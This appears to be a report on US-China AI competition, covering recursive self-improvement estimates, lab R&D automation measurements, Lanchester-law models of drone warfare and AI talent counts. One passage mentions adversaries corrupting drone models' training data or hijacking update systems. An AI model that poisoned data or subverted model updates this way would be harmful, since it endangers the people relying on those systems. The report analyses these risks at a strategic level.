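These rates broadly fit Davidson and Houlden's even split of recent progress between software and hardware. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips would need a software lead of 21 months to make up the difference if algorithms improved threefold per year, and ten months if they improved tenfold. A six-month lead would offset only a 1.7-fold gap in chips at the slower rate and a 3.2-fold gap at the faster one. Leads as long as recent ones could therefore cancel a large advantage in chips only if software progress became much faster.

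Software progress may itself depend on hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations to find the sources of past gains. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed only a factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year. If new discoveries follow this pattern, a developer whose compute stopped growing would soon lose much of its software progress too.

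Cunningham and colleagues offer a less discouraging explanation. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods. This would matter especially to Chinese developers.

### Testing the feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the process in which AI improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer's staff and chips stayed the same. In their model, this requires

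return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are estimated to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The effect of algorithms on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an estimated 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

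To test whether AI progress is speeding itself up, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

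This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, which the observed 9 per cent exceeds. But 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from employees' own impressions, and making staff more productive does not provide more chips for experiments. If labour contributes a third of research output and the elasticity is 1, fourfold productivity raises total output by a factor of 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point. The 9 and 3 per cent figures are both averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest gain per point could be considerably larger.

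Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also disputes the survey result, and raises the question of how much faster people have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research guesses about five times, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply something like eight. Anthropic thought in April 2026 that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which implies about forty. The highest of these estimates is eight times the lowest, so they can lead to very different forecasts.

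Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. AI can improve by taking over more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing its existing tasks with less compute, which he calls efficiency. In his model, a runaway acceleration needs both. If AI needs very little compute but cannot do certain tasks, the people doing those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI can do almost every task but does not become more efficient, the developer has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers across more and more tasks.

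Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving fast enough to sustain the loop and that efficiency is only just doing so. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs at least 2. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. A runaway acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of them, though he cautions that this figure is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

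The efficiency result depends on the measurement used. Tadepalli's test divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, and the loop requires a ratio above 1. His pooled estimate is 1.07. The estimate from science questions alone is 1.36, and the one that counts only gains independent of scale is 0.10. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out compute for experiments, so his 49 per cent figure does not account for the bottleneck that sceptics worry about most.

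### Measurements inside the laboratories

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, measures more directly how much research AI does. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the fourth, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest, AI works without people. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent. It did not reach the highest level in any of the work measured.

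Anthropic reported these figures itself, deriving them from Slack messages and other internal records and using its own models to rate the work. It sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals. An outsider cannot tell whether Claude leads the work that matters most or the work that is easiest to hand over.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code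 faster than people can review it.

In September 2026 OpenAI also announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. OpenAI had earlier reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the increase suggests that OpenAI thinks AI labour is worth taking chips away from other research.

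AI performs unevenly across specific tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce published research from the original code and data, on which models went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues find that models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. AI might therefore speed up the parts of research with easily checked answers and then stall. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, even a perfect engineer could only double its speed.

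The best evidence about the overall pace comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. AI still mainly helps people, and cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

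This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own index, because METR reached its conclusions independently and measured results instead of activity. It also suggests that Anthropic was too cautious in April, when it thought a doubling was a long way off. But it does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues (two of whom, including Cunningham, work at METR). A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, and Anthropic's stock of chips was growing the whole time.

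Sceptics can reply that a few models have a large effect on the measured trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's data from April, finds that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. The pace has also nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024 and links it to the arrival of reasoning models. A single discovery can produce a burst of progress that looks much like the start of a feedback loop.

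Another objection is that publicly released models show little change in the rate of progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this was a reasonable position but says that including Anthropic's unreleased models rules it out. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The unreleased models strengthen the case for an acceleration, but an extrapolation needs a reliable starting rate, and a range of 1.3 to 3 covers both modest and dramatic improvements.

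METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding matters most for the dispute about hardware, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals could copy at least part of the speed-up.

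### What a bottleneck would mean for competition

If experiments limit progress, research output should rise roughly in line with compute. The American advantage of about seven to one in chips would then give it an advantage in research too. China could run more experiments by testing smaller models, but many of the best methods may work only at large scale, so its researchers could learn less from each test.

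A high elasticity would give the side with fewer chips a better chance, but China would first have to make its AI researchers about seven times as efficient to run as many as the United States. It might do this by discovering something its rivals had not, but having more AI researchers would make the United States more likely to make that discovery first.

The number of chips does not stay fixed either. A developer with a better model can earn more, raise more from investors and buy more compute, which helps it build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, slower than the one through software alone. This loop lets a country turn a lead in quality into mass, provided it can build the data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

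## Quality and numbers in combat between AI-enabled forces

Drone warfare is the part of AI competition that most resembles the Second World War, because armies lose drones in huge numbers and have to replace them. A country with better software might still beat a larger fleet. How much better its drones would need to be depends on how the two sides fight. Analysts usually start with Lanchester's equations, which date from the time of the First World War.

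### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester imagined two forces, A and B, in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy. Each side then loses units at a rate set by how many enemies are firing and how good they are:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

*A* and *B* are the numbers of units still fighting. α (alpha) is the rate at which one unit of A destroys enemies, and β (beta) is the rate for one unit of B. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

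dA/dB = βB ÷ αA, so αA dA = βB dB

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

αA² − βB² = constant

If this quantity is positive, B runs out of units first and A wins. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the *square* of the number of units, hence the name "square law". To break even, a side outnumbered N to 1 needs units N² times as effective, which means four times as effective at two to one and nine times at three to one.

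Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. If 100 units fight 50 equally good ones to the end, the larger side loses only about 13 and has about 87 left (the square root of 100² − 50²).

Lanchester's linear law covers two other kinds of fighting. One is a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where extra soldiers have to wait their turn. The other is unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding. A crowded wood makes it easier to hit someone, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

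dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

The same steps now give αA − βB = constant. A side's strength is proportional to its number of units rather than the square of that number, so a side outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as effective to match its opponent. In a fight between 100 and 50 equal units, the larger side would have 50 left instead of 87.

If one weapon costs *k* times as much as another, a government can buy *k* times as many of the cheaper one for the same money. To match them, each expensive weapon has to be *k*² times as effective under the square law, but only *k* times as effective under the linear law.

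| Price of the better unit | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4.7 times as much | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| 10 times as much | 10 times | 100 times |

The square law works against air forces because fighters have been getting more expensive for decades. Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, joked that by 2054 the whole American defence budget would buy a single aircraft. If the price of a fighter doubles and the budget stays the same, the air force can buy half as many, and each must be four times as effective to keep the fleet as strong as before. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's attempt to escape this trend by fielding thousands of cheaper, autonomous "collaborative combat aircraft".

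### RAND's jets and drones

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, uses the square law to argue that AI will favour numbers. Its historical example is the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which it credits with being about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, the Americans could have offset that advantage with three times as many aircraft, since three squared is nine.

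Allied fighters heavily outnumbered the Me 262, so its defeat doesn't show whether three to one would have been enough. The Americans also used tactics that the equations leave out, such as attacking the jets during takeoff and landing, when their speed was little help.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's modern version, in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left.

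ScienceBlog's claim that the fighters kill nine aircraft for every one they lose would be true only if the two sides had equal numbers. Under the square law, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting, so at the odds in the example the fighters begin by destroying about 2.8 drones for each loss and average 2.2 over the whole battle. An air force that saw this result might conclude that its fighters were much worse than promised, when they were only outnumbered.

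Burdette's team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage a force can have against a sophisticated opponent. But an earlier RAND air-combat analysis, discussed in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, gave American aircraft an advantage of 27 to 1, and greater numbers still overcame it. Under the square law, that takes a numerical advantage of a little over five to one. The Strategist concluded that success in the air would depend on numbers, persistence and technical quality, "probably in that order".

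RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. By the square law, the J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective to be worth the money, so it is a good purchase if it is 27 times as effective but not if it is only nine times as effective. RAND's argument therefore depends heavily on the ceiling on quality, and AI might raise that ceiling, since better software could improve the expensive aircraft as well as the cheap ones.

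RAND expects AI to favour numbers mostly because of cost. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, all of which add weight. It also needs no pilot training, so an air force could store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to overcome better weapons. RAND thinks robotic aircraft could let that side field the larger force for less.

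Cheap weapons have also become more accurate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of inexpensive drones that can hit targets as accurately as costly cruise missiles once did. In the Second World War, air forces had to send many bombers because most bombs missed. With small drones that find their own targets, a force gives up less accuracy by choosing cheap weapons than it once did.

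The report's conclusions are more cautious than the battle it describes suggests. According to its key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage for some applications, while the most sophisticated weapons keep important roles. The report warns the United States against assuming that an early lead in AI will be unassailable. It recommends experiments with mass and deception, including expendable combat aircraft that need no runway.

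### The Chinese version

On 17 March 2026, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article on winning by quantity in swarm operations. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) reports that the article cites Lanchester's square law and argues that large swarms of cheap drones could partly replace the pursuit of peak performance, which had driven up the cost of research, production and maintenance.

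According to the PLA Daily article, China would have to control costs, mass-produce the drones and keep supplying them to units. It says drones can reduce the importance of morale because they do not suffer from fatigue or stress, but that people remain essential for strategy, planning and unexpected events. McCauley, a former American intelligence officer, thinks this insistence on human control could make autonomous swarms less effective. He also suspects that the wars in Ukraine and Iran influenced the article, though it mentions neither.

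A newspaper article is weak evidence about what China will buy, and McCauley says only that such ideas *could* change its priorities. It is more telling that RAND and PLA Daily apply the same law and recommend similar things. If both countries choose numbers, China should gain more because it has the larger drone industry. American interest in mass is partly a response to this. McNally (2025), writing in *War on the Rocks*, argues that the US Air Force cannot overcome China's range and numbers by buying crewed aircraft alone. Layton, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, describes a war that favours China because American industry cannot quickly replace American losses, and the American technological advantage shrinks as the fighting goes on.

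### Testing the square law

ScienceBlog says the cheaper swarm wins "every time". That is true in the equations, which include no randomness, but the result is close enough that small changes in the assumptions reverse it.

| Change to the battle of 300 fighters and 950 drones | Winner | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drones | 304 |
| Jamming stops a tenth of the drones | Fighters | 94 |
| Only 300 drones can fire at once | Fighters | 191 |
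| Linear law replaces the square law | Fighters | 194 |
| Fighters are 27 times as effective, instead of 9 | Fighters | 238 |
| Drones bring 950 convincing decoys | Drones | 705 |

The linear law is the most important of these changes because real air combat may be closer to it. In statistical studies of the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War, air combat did not follow the square law, and concentrating fighters brought no advantage of the kind Lanchester described. Dogfights often break up into small encounters, and most of the aircraft in a large formation are out of range at any one moment. This undermines the Me 262 calculation in particular, because under the linear law a jet nine times as effective as a Mustang could break even against nine of them.

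Evidence from ground combat also fails to support the square law. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted several versions of Lanchester's equations to daily records of the 1943 tank battle of Kursk. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. One difficulty is that the equations assume α and β are constant, while real armies attack, dig in, run short of fuel and change tactics from day to day. The equations are still useful for showing which assumptions favour numbers, but they are a poor guide to who would win a particular battle.

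The square law assumes that every drone can attack from the start, but short-range drones at the back of a swarm have to wait for a gap. If waiting drones replace losses, the 950-drone swarm in RAND's example wins only if more than about 646 can fire at once. Below that threshold, the same swarm loses to the fighters. Longer-ranged weapons or better coordination could therefore matter more than several hundred more drones.

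Human control creates a similar limit. If a person has to approve each attack, the number of trained operators may determine how many drones can fire at once. A country that lets its software choose targets would avoid this limit, but it would also accept the software's mistakes.

Deception can help either side. ScienceBlog describes RAND's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. In the table, the fighters cannot tell armed drones from decoys, so they waste half their shots and more than twice as many drones survive. Defenders can also hide, and if the swarm has to search an area without knowing where they are, combat moves towards the linear law and the swarm loses some of the benefit of its size.

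RAND argues that even very capable AI could not see through all this. One reason it gives is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, so this obstacle is weaker than it sounds. RAND's stronger point is that an AI system cannot analyse information it does not have.

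Under the square law, jamming that disables half a swarm cuts its strength to a quarter. In RAND's example, the drone side needs 900 aircraft to break even, so the fighters would win if jamming stopped only 6 per cent of the drones.

Weapons that affect a whole area also reduce the value of numbers. A microwave beam that burns out every drone in its path destroys more of them when the swarm is denser. If the defender has such weapons and the drones must aim at individual targets, the swarm's strength grows only in proportion to its size. The extreme case is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considers this a possible countermeasure to military AI, and finds that using military AI does not make such an attack more likely.

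### Why large forces have to spread out

Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire, in which losses build up gradually. A missile or an attack drone arrives as part of a salvo. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses equations that Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed for this kind of battle. In simplified form,

ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

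Suppose ten ships can each stop four missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 40 missiles disables no ships, a salvo of 50 disables five, and a salvo of 60 disables all ten. The number of missiles therefore matters a great deal near the point where the salvo overwhelms the defence, and hardly at all below it.

The side that finds its enemy first can also win before the enemy fires back. Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one, and his advice became "Fire effectively first", although he had set out to show that navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships.

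Davis, a US Army colonel, applies this to land warfare. Soldiers still have to gather to take or hold ground, but a large group attracts drones and artillery from far away. He calls this the "mass effect". He argues that an attacking force should spread out while enemy drones can reach it, suppress them, come together briefly for the assault, and spread out again. Hughes's equations apply during the approach and Lanchester's during the assault.

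Cheap drones make it valuable to own many weapons but dangerous to put many soldiers in one place. Tanks are especially vulnerable. Davis calculates that a drone operator could send six drones, one after another, at an American M1A2 tank before the tank came close enough to shoot back. The tank's gun and armour are of limited use when the operator can attack from beyond its range.

### Ukraine and Iran

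Ukraine shows how quickly a medium-sized economy can achieve mass with drones. By Davis's figures from late 2025, it was producing four million a year, or about 11,000 a day. The United States was then making 50,000 rounds of 155 mm artillery ammunition a month, so Ukraine was building nearly seven drones for every American shell. This comparison makes the drones look more powerful than they are, since few of them could even lift a shell of that size. Davis expects artillery and drones to work together.

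Much of the appeal of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers through a camera, is their low price. An army can build more than 130 of them for the cost of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Davis says that even if only one in ten succeeded, they would have 13 times the effect. This assumes that the Javelin always hits and that one drone does as much damage as one missile, but a 13-fold advantage leaves a large margin for error. FPV drones reportedly account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

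Other price comparisons are less convincing. Davis compares an SM-3 interceptor, which costs more than $15 million, with drones that cost the Houthi movement in Yemen between $2,000 and $20,000, a ratio of at least 750 to 1. But the SM-3 is built to stop ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and a ship would normally use a cheaper weapon against a drone. Bing West compares a $2 million interceptor with a $50,000 drone, a ratio of 40 to 1, which is still hard to sustain for long.

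When Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, visited Ukraine in 2024, most drones on both sides were still remotely piloted rather than autonomous. Scharre points out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that such drones depend completely on their communications links. Jamming those links was therefore an obvious defence, and both armies looked for ways around it. Davis reports that they often adapted to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Some drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, and others use AI to steer themselves over the last part of the flight.

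An American lead in large AI models does not transfer easily to weapons as small as drones. Davis estimates that an Nvidia H100 and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms to a drone, but that the power on board would run the chip for roughly ten seconds. Most drones rely on a ground station for heavy computing. A drone that must work without a link to one needs a small, efficient model, and China's shortage of the largest chips is much less of a handicap for such models.

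The robots also need people to load munitions, change settings, repair damage and carry the drones forward. Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher whom Davis quotes, found that automation "does not lead to leaner land forces". A factory's output therefore helps an army only to the extent that the army can deliver it to people who can use it.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran was a different test because the two sides were so unequal. In *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay translated into Arabic, Scharre (2026) recounts that American forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 radar plane. When Scharre wrote, Iran still controlled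 the Strait of Hormuz, and he judged that the United States had not achieved its aims.

Scharre argues that drones and AI are spreading too widely to give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. The case for cheap drones is a little weaker than his totals suggest, because missiles, not drones, destroyed the E-3 at its base. But Iran did show that a much weaker country can use numbers to keep a stronger one from getting what it wants, though the Allies achieved more by using numbers to defeat their enemies outright.

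Some of the American losses were drones, which can be too expensive to lose even though they carry no pilot. Defense Daily's *Drones May Play Significant Role in Future Air Superiority* reports that the US Air Force lost 45 MQ-9A Reapers over Iran, each costing at least $16 million, for a total of at least $720 million. At West's price of $50,000 each, all 4,400 of Iran's drones would have cost $220 million.

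Distance also affects how well lessons from these wars apply to a conflict over Taiwan. Cheap drones in Ukraine regularly reach targets more than 30 kilometres away, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A drone needs more fuel or a larger battery to cross it, and sensors and weapons to fight other aircraft on arrival. Each addition raises the drone's price and makes it a little more like the fighters it is supposed to replace.

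### One update, one flaw

An army can improve weapons it has already built by updating their software. A wartime factory could put a better engine in next month's tanks, but the tanks at the front kept their old engines until mechanics could replace them. An update to targeting software can reach every compatible drone that connects to the network.

A software update can have a large effect. Suppose one doubles the effectiveness of all 950 drones in RAND's example. Under the square law, this is equivalent to adding nearly 400 of the old drones, for a total of about 1,340. Under the linear law, it is equivalent to adding 950. An update could also help the fighters, which would need to become only 12 per cent more effective to win instead of lose. That is a modest improvement for software and would require no new aircraft.

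Quality and numbers support each other, because a country with more drones gains more from a better program. If China has more drones and can copy or match American software within months, an American advantage in programming may do little to offset the difference in numbers. Enemies can also recover crashed drones. The software in one may reveal how the rest behave, and perhaps include the model's weights.

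Frequent updates make RAND's plan to store drones like missiles less attractive. If two armies adapt to each other every 12 weeks, a drone that has spent three years in a warehouse is about 13 rounds of changes behind. Software updates can make some of those changes, but they cannot add a fibre-optic spool or a radio that works on a different frequency. A country may be better off with factories that can quickly build the latest design than with a huge stock of older drones.

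Drones running the same software share its flaws, so they can all fail together. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. The number that work will rarely be far from 900. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all of them, the average is still 900, but one time in ten the army has no working drones.

Weapons in the 1940s could also share flaws. The American Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took until late 1943 to correct its main faults. A software fault can be quicker to fix, but it can also affect every machine at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many had to be repaired by hand, which an army in the middle of a battle might not have time to do.

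An enemy could look for such a flaw. It might find a pattern that makes the drones mistake a truck for a tree, corrupt the data that trains their models, or break into the system that distributes updates. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, notes that researchers have mostly examined the benefits of working military AI and paid little attention to how disrupting it could threaten strategic stability. The Atlantic Council considers these weaknesses much like existing cyber risks, but expects the consequences to grow as armed forces depend more on AI.

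An army could divide its fleet among several independently written programs, so that a single flaw would ground only part of it. Even then, under the square law, losing half the fleet would leave only a quarter of its strength. The army would also have to write, test and update each program separately, and would lose some of the savings that made a large, uniform fleet cheap.

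## A few exceptional researchers or many trained ones

Japan entered the Pacific war with superb naval aviators but trained too few replacements. War on the Rocks argues that the Japanese navy never recovered from losing more than 100 aviators at Midway. The United States rotated experienced pilots home to train large classes, and it beat the best Japanese pilots with many pilots who were good enough.

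Countries competing in AI have a similar choice between recruiting a few exceptional researchers and training many competent ones. But they lose researchers to emigration rather than combat, and those who leave often go to work in a rival country.

### The case for an elite

Very small teams made some of the advances behind modern AI. Three people built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current boom, and eight wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model listed 194 people, only 18 of them as core contributors. Four of the 18 had also been the core contributors to an earlier coding model.

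Research output is also very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*², so for every hundred who publish one paper, about one publishes ten. A report on OpenAI's o1 model had 265 authors, with a mean of 4,403 citations each but a median of only 338, so the less-cited half had at most about 4 per cent of the citations. Citations exaggerate differences in ability, because they build up over a career and everyone on a famous paper gets credit for it, but that probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large.

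Companies pay as if the best researchers are worth far more than good ones. In 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was offering packages of $100 million, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. Some Chinese companies now authorise headhunters to match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, and *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes the growing number of researchers who accept such offers. It says technical managers typically earn 2 million to 3 million yuan a year, or about $290,000 to $430,000. One of Meta's packages would cover at least 230 of these salaries for a year.

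A price like Meta's can make sense because a leading researcher helps decide how a laboratory uses its chips. If one person's judgement made $10 billion of computing 1 per cent more productive, that judgement would be worth $100 million. But the company may be paying partly to keep the researcher away from a competitor, which helps the company without improving the country's research.

Losing one exceptional person can also matter more than keeping several others. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019. Only ten had moved to Chinese institutions by 2025, but one of them was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3.

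### The case for breadth

Small teams depend on many other people. AlexNet's creators trained it on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that nearly 50,000 online workers had helped label. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, 30 of whom worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

Chipmaking needs even more trained workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. Individuals matter too. Many people credit Liang Mong-song, who had worked for TSMC and Samsung, with much of SMIC's progress after he joined it in 2017. But when he tried to resign three years later, he wrote that more than 2,000 engineers had done the work under him.

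The number of people needed varies greatly with the task. The figure for GPT-5 below comes from The Economist and includes marketing, design and leadership staff. The last figure is a Chinese government estimate that Liu cites.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Authors of the transformer paper | 8 |
| Core contributors to DeepSeek R1 | 18 |
| Contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 483 |
| AI specialists that China lacks | over 5 million |

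The estimate of 5 million depends on who counts as a specialist, but even a tenth of that would be a thousand times the size of the GPT-5 team. A government could staff a frontier laboratory by recruiting a few hundred people from abroad, but not its hospitals and factories, where Ding thinks a broad base of engineers matters most.

Training more people should also produce more exceptional ones. Suppose research ability follows a bell curve and two countries train their students equally well. If one trains four times as many, it will have four times as many people above any given level. However, the other country could match its number of researchers at the one-in-a-million level by raising its own students' average ability by about 0.3 standard deviations. Slightly better training can therefore offset a large difference in numbers at the very top, though it helps much less in filling millions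 of ordinary engineering jobs.

China trains more scientists and engineers than the United States. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 science and engineering doctorates a year by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, where many go to foreign students. About 40 per cent of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the proportion in Western countries, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

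### Counting the best researchers

The best-known counts of leading AI researchers come from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Its staff took a random sample of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and looked up each author's education and employer. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin. The Economist later applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025.

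| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese graduates who were in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 2022 sample of 186 papers. The same reasoning gives a margin of about 4 points for 600 papers, so China's five-point lead in 2025 is uncertain, but the change since 2019 is much too large to be due to chance. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a slightly wider lead from a study by the think tank Carnegie China, with 40.6 per cent of top researchers working in China and 34.2 per cent in the United States.

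The Economist says that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend continues. The trend has been slowing, though. China's share rose by 17 points between 2019 and 2022 but by only 9 in the next three years. If the changes in both countries' shares halved again, China would have about 1.5 times as many in 2028.

The United States can have a smaller share of researchers without having fewer of them. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that it accepted 5,290 in 2025. If we multiply these totals by each country's share of authors, the American contribution doubled from the equivalent of about 840 papers to 1,690, while China's grew twelvefold, from about 160 to 1,960.

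MacroPolo calls these authors the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, a figure based on the conference's acceptance rate for papers. That rate is a poor way to rank people, because a student who ran one experiment counts as much as the person who had the idea. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) still put the United States far ahead in 2022 for the most elite group, the roughly 2 per cent whose papers earned a formal talk.

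Counts of conference papers also over-represent people who have reasons to publish. Chinese academics often need papers for promotion, as The Economist points out, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. The counts also leave out most of the engineers who build data centres and chip factories. NeurIPS authorship is a reasonable measure of how many trained researchers a country has, but a poor guide to who does the most important frontier research.

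### DeepSeek's authors

Studying the staff of one successful developer avoids some of these problems. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of publications, to trace the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, most of them for just one year.

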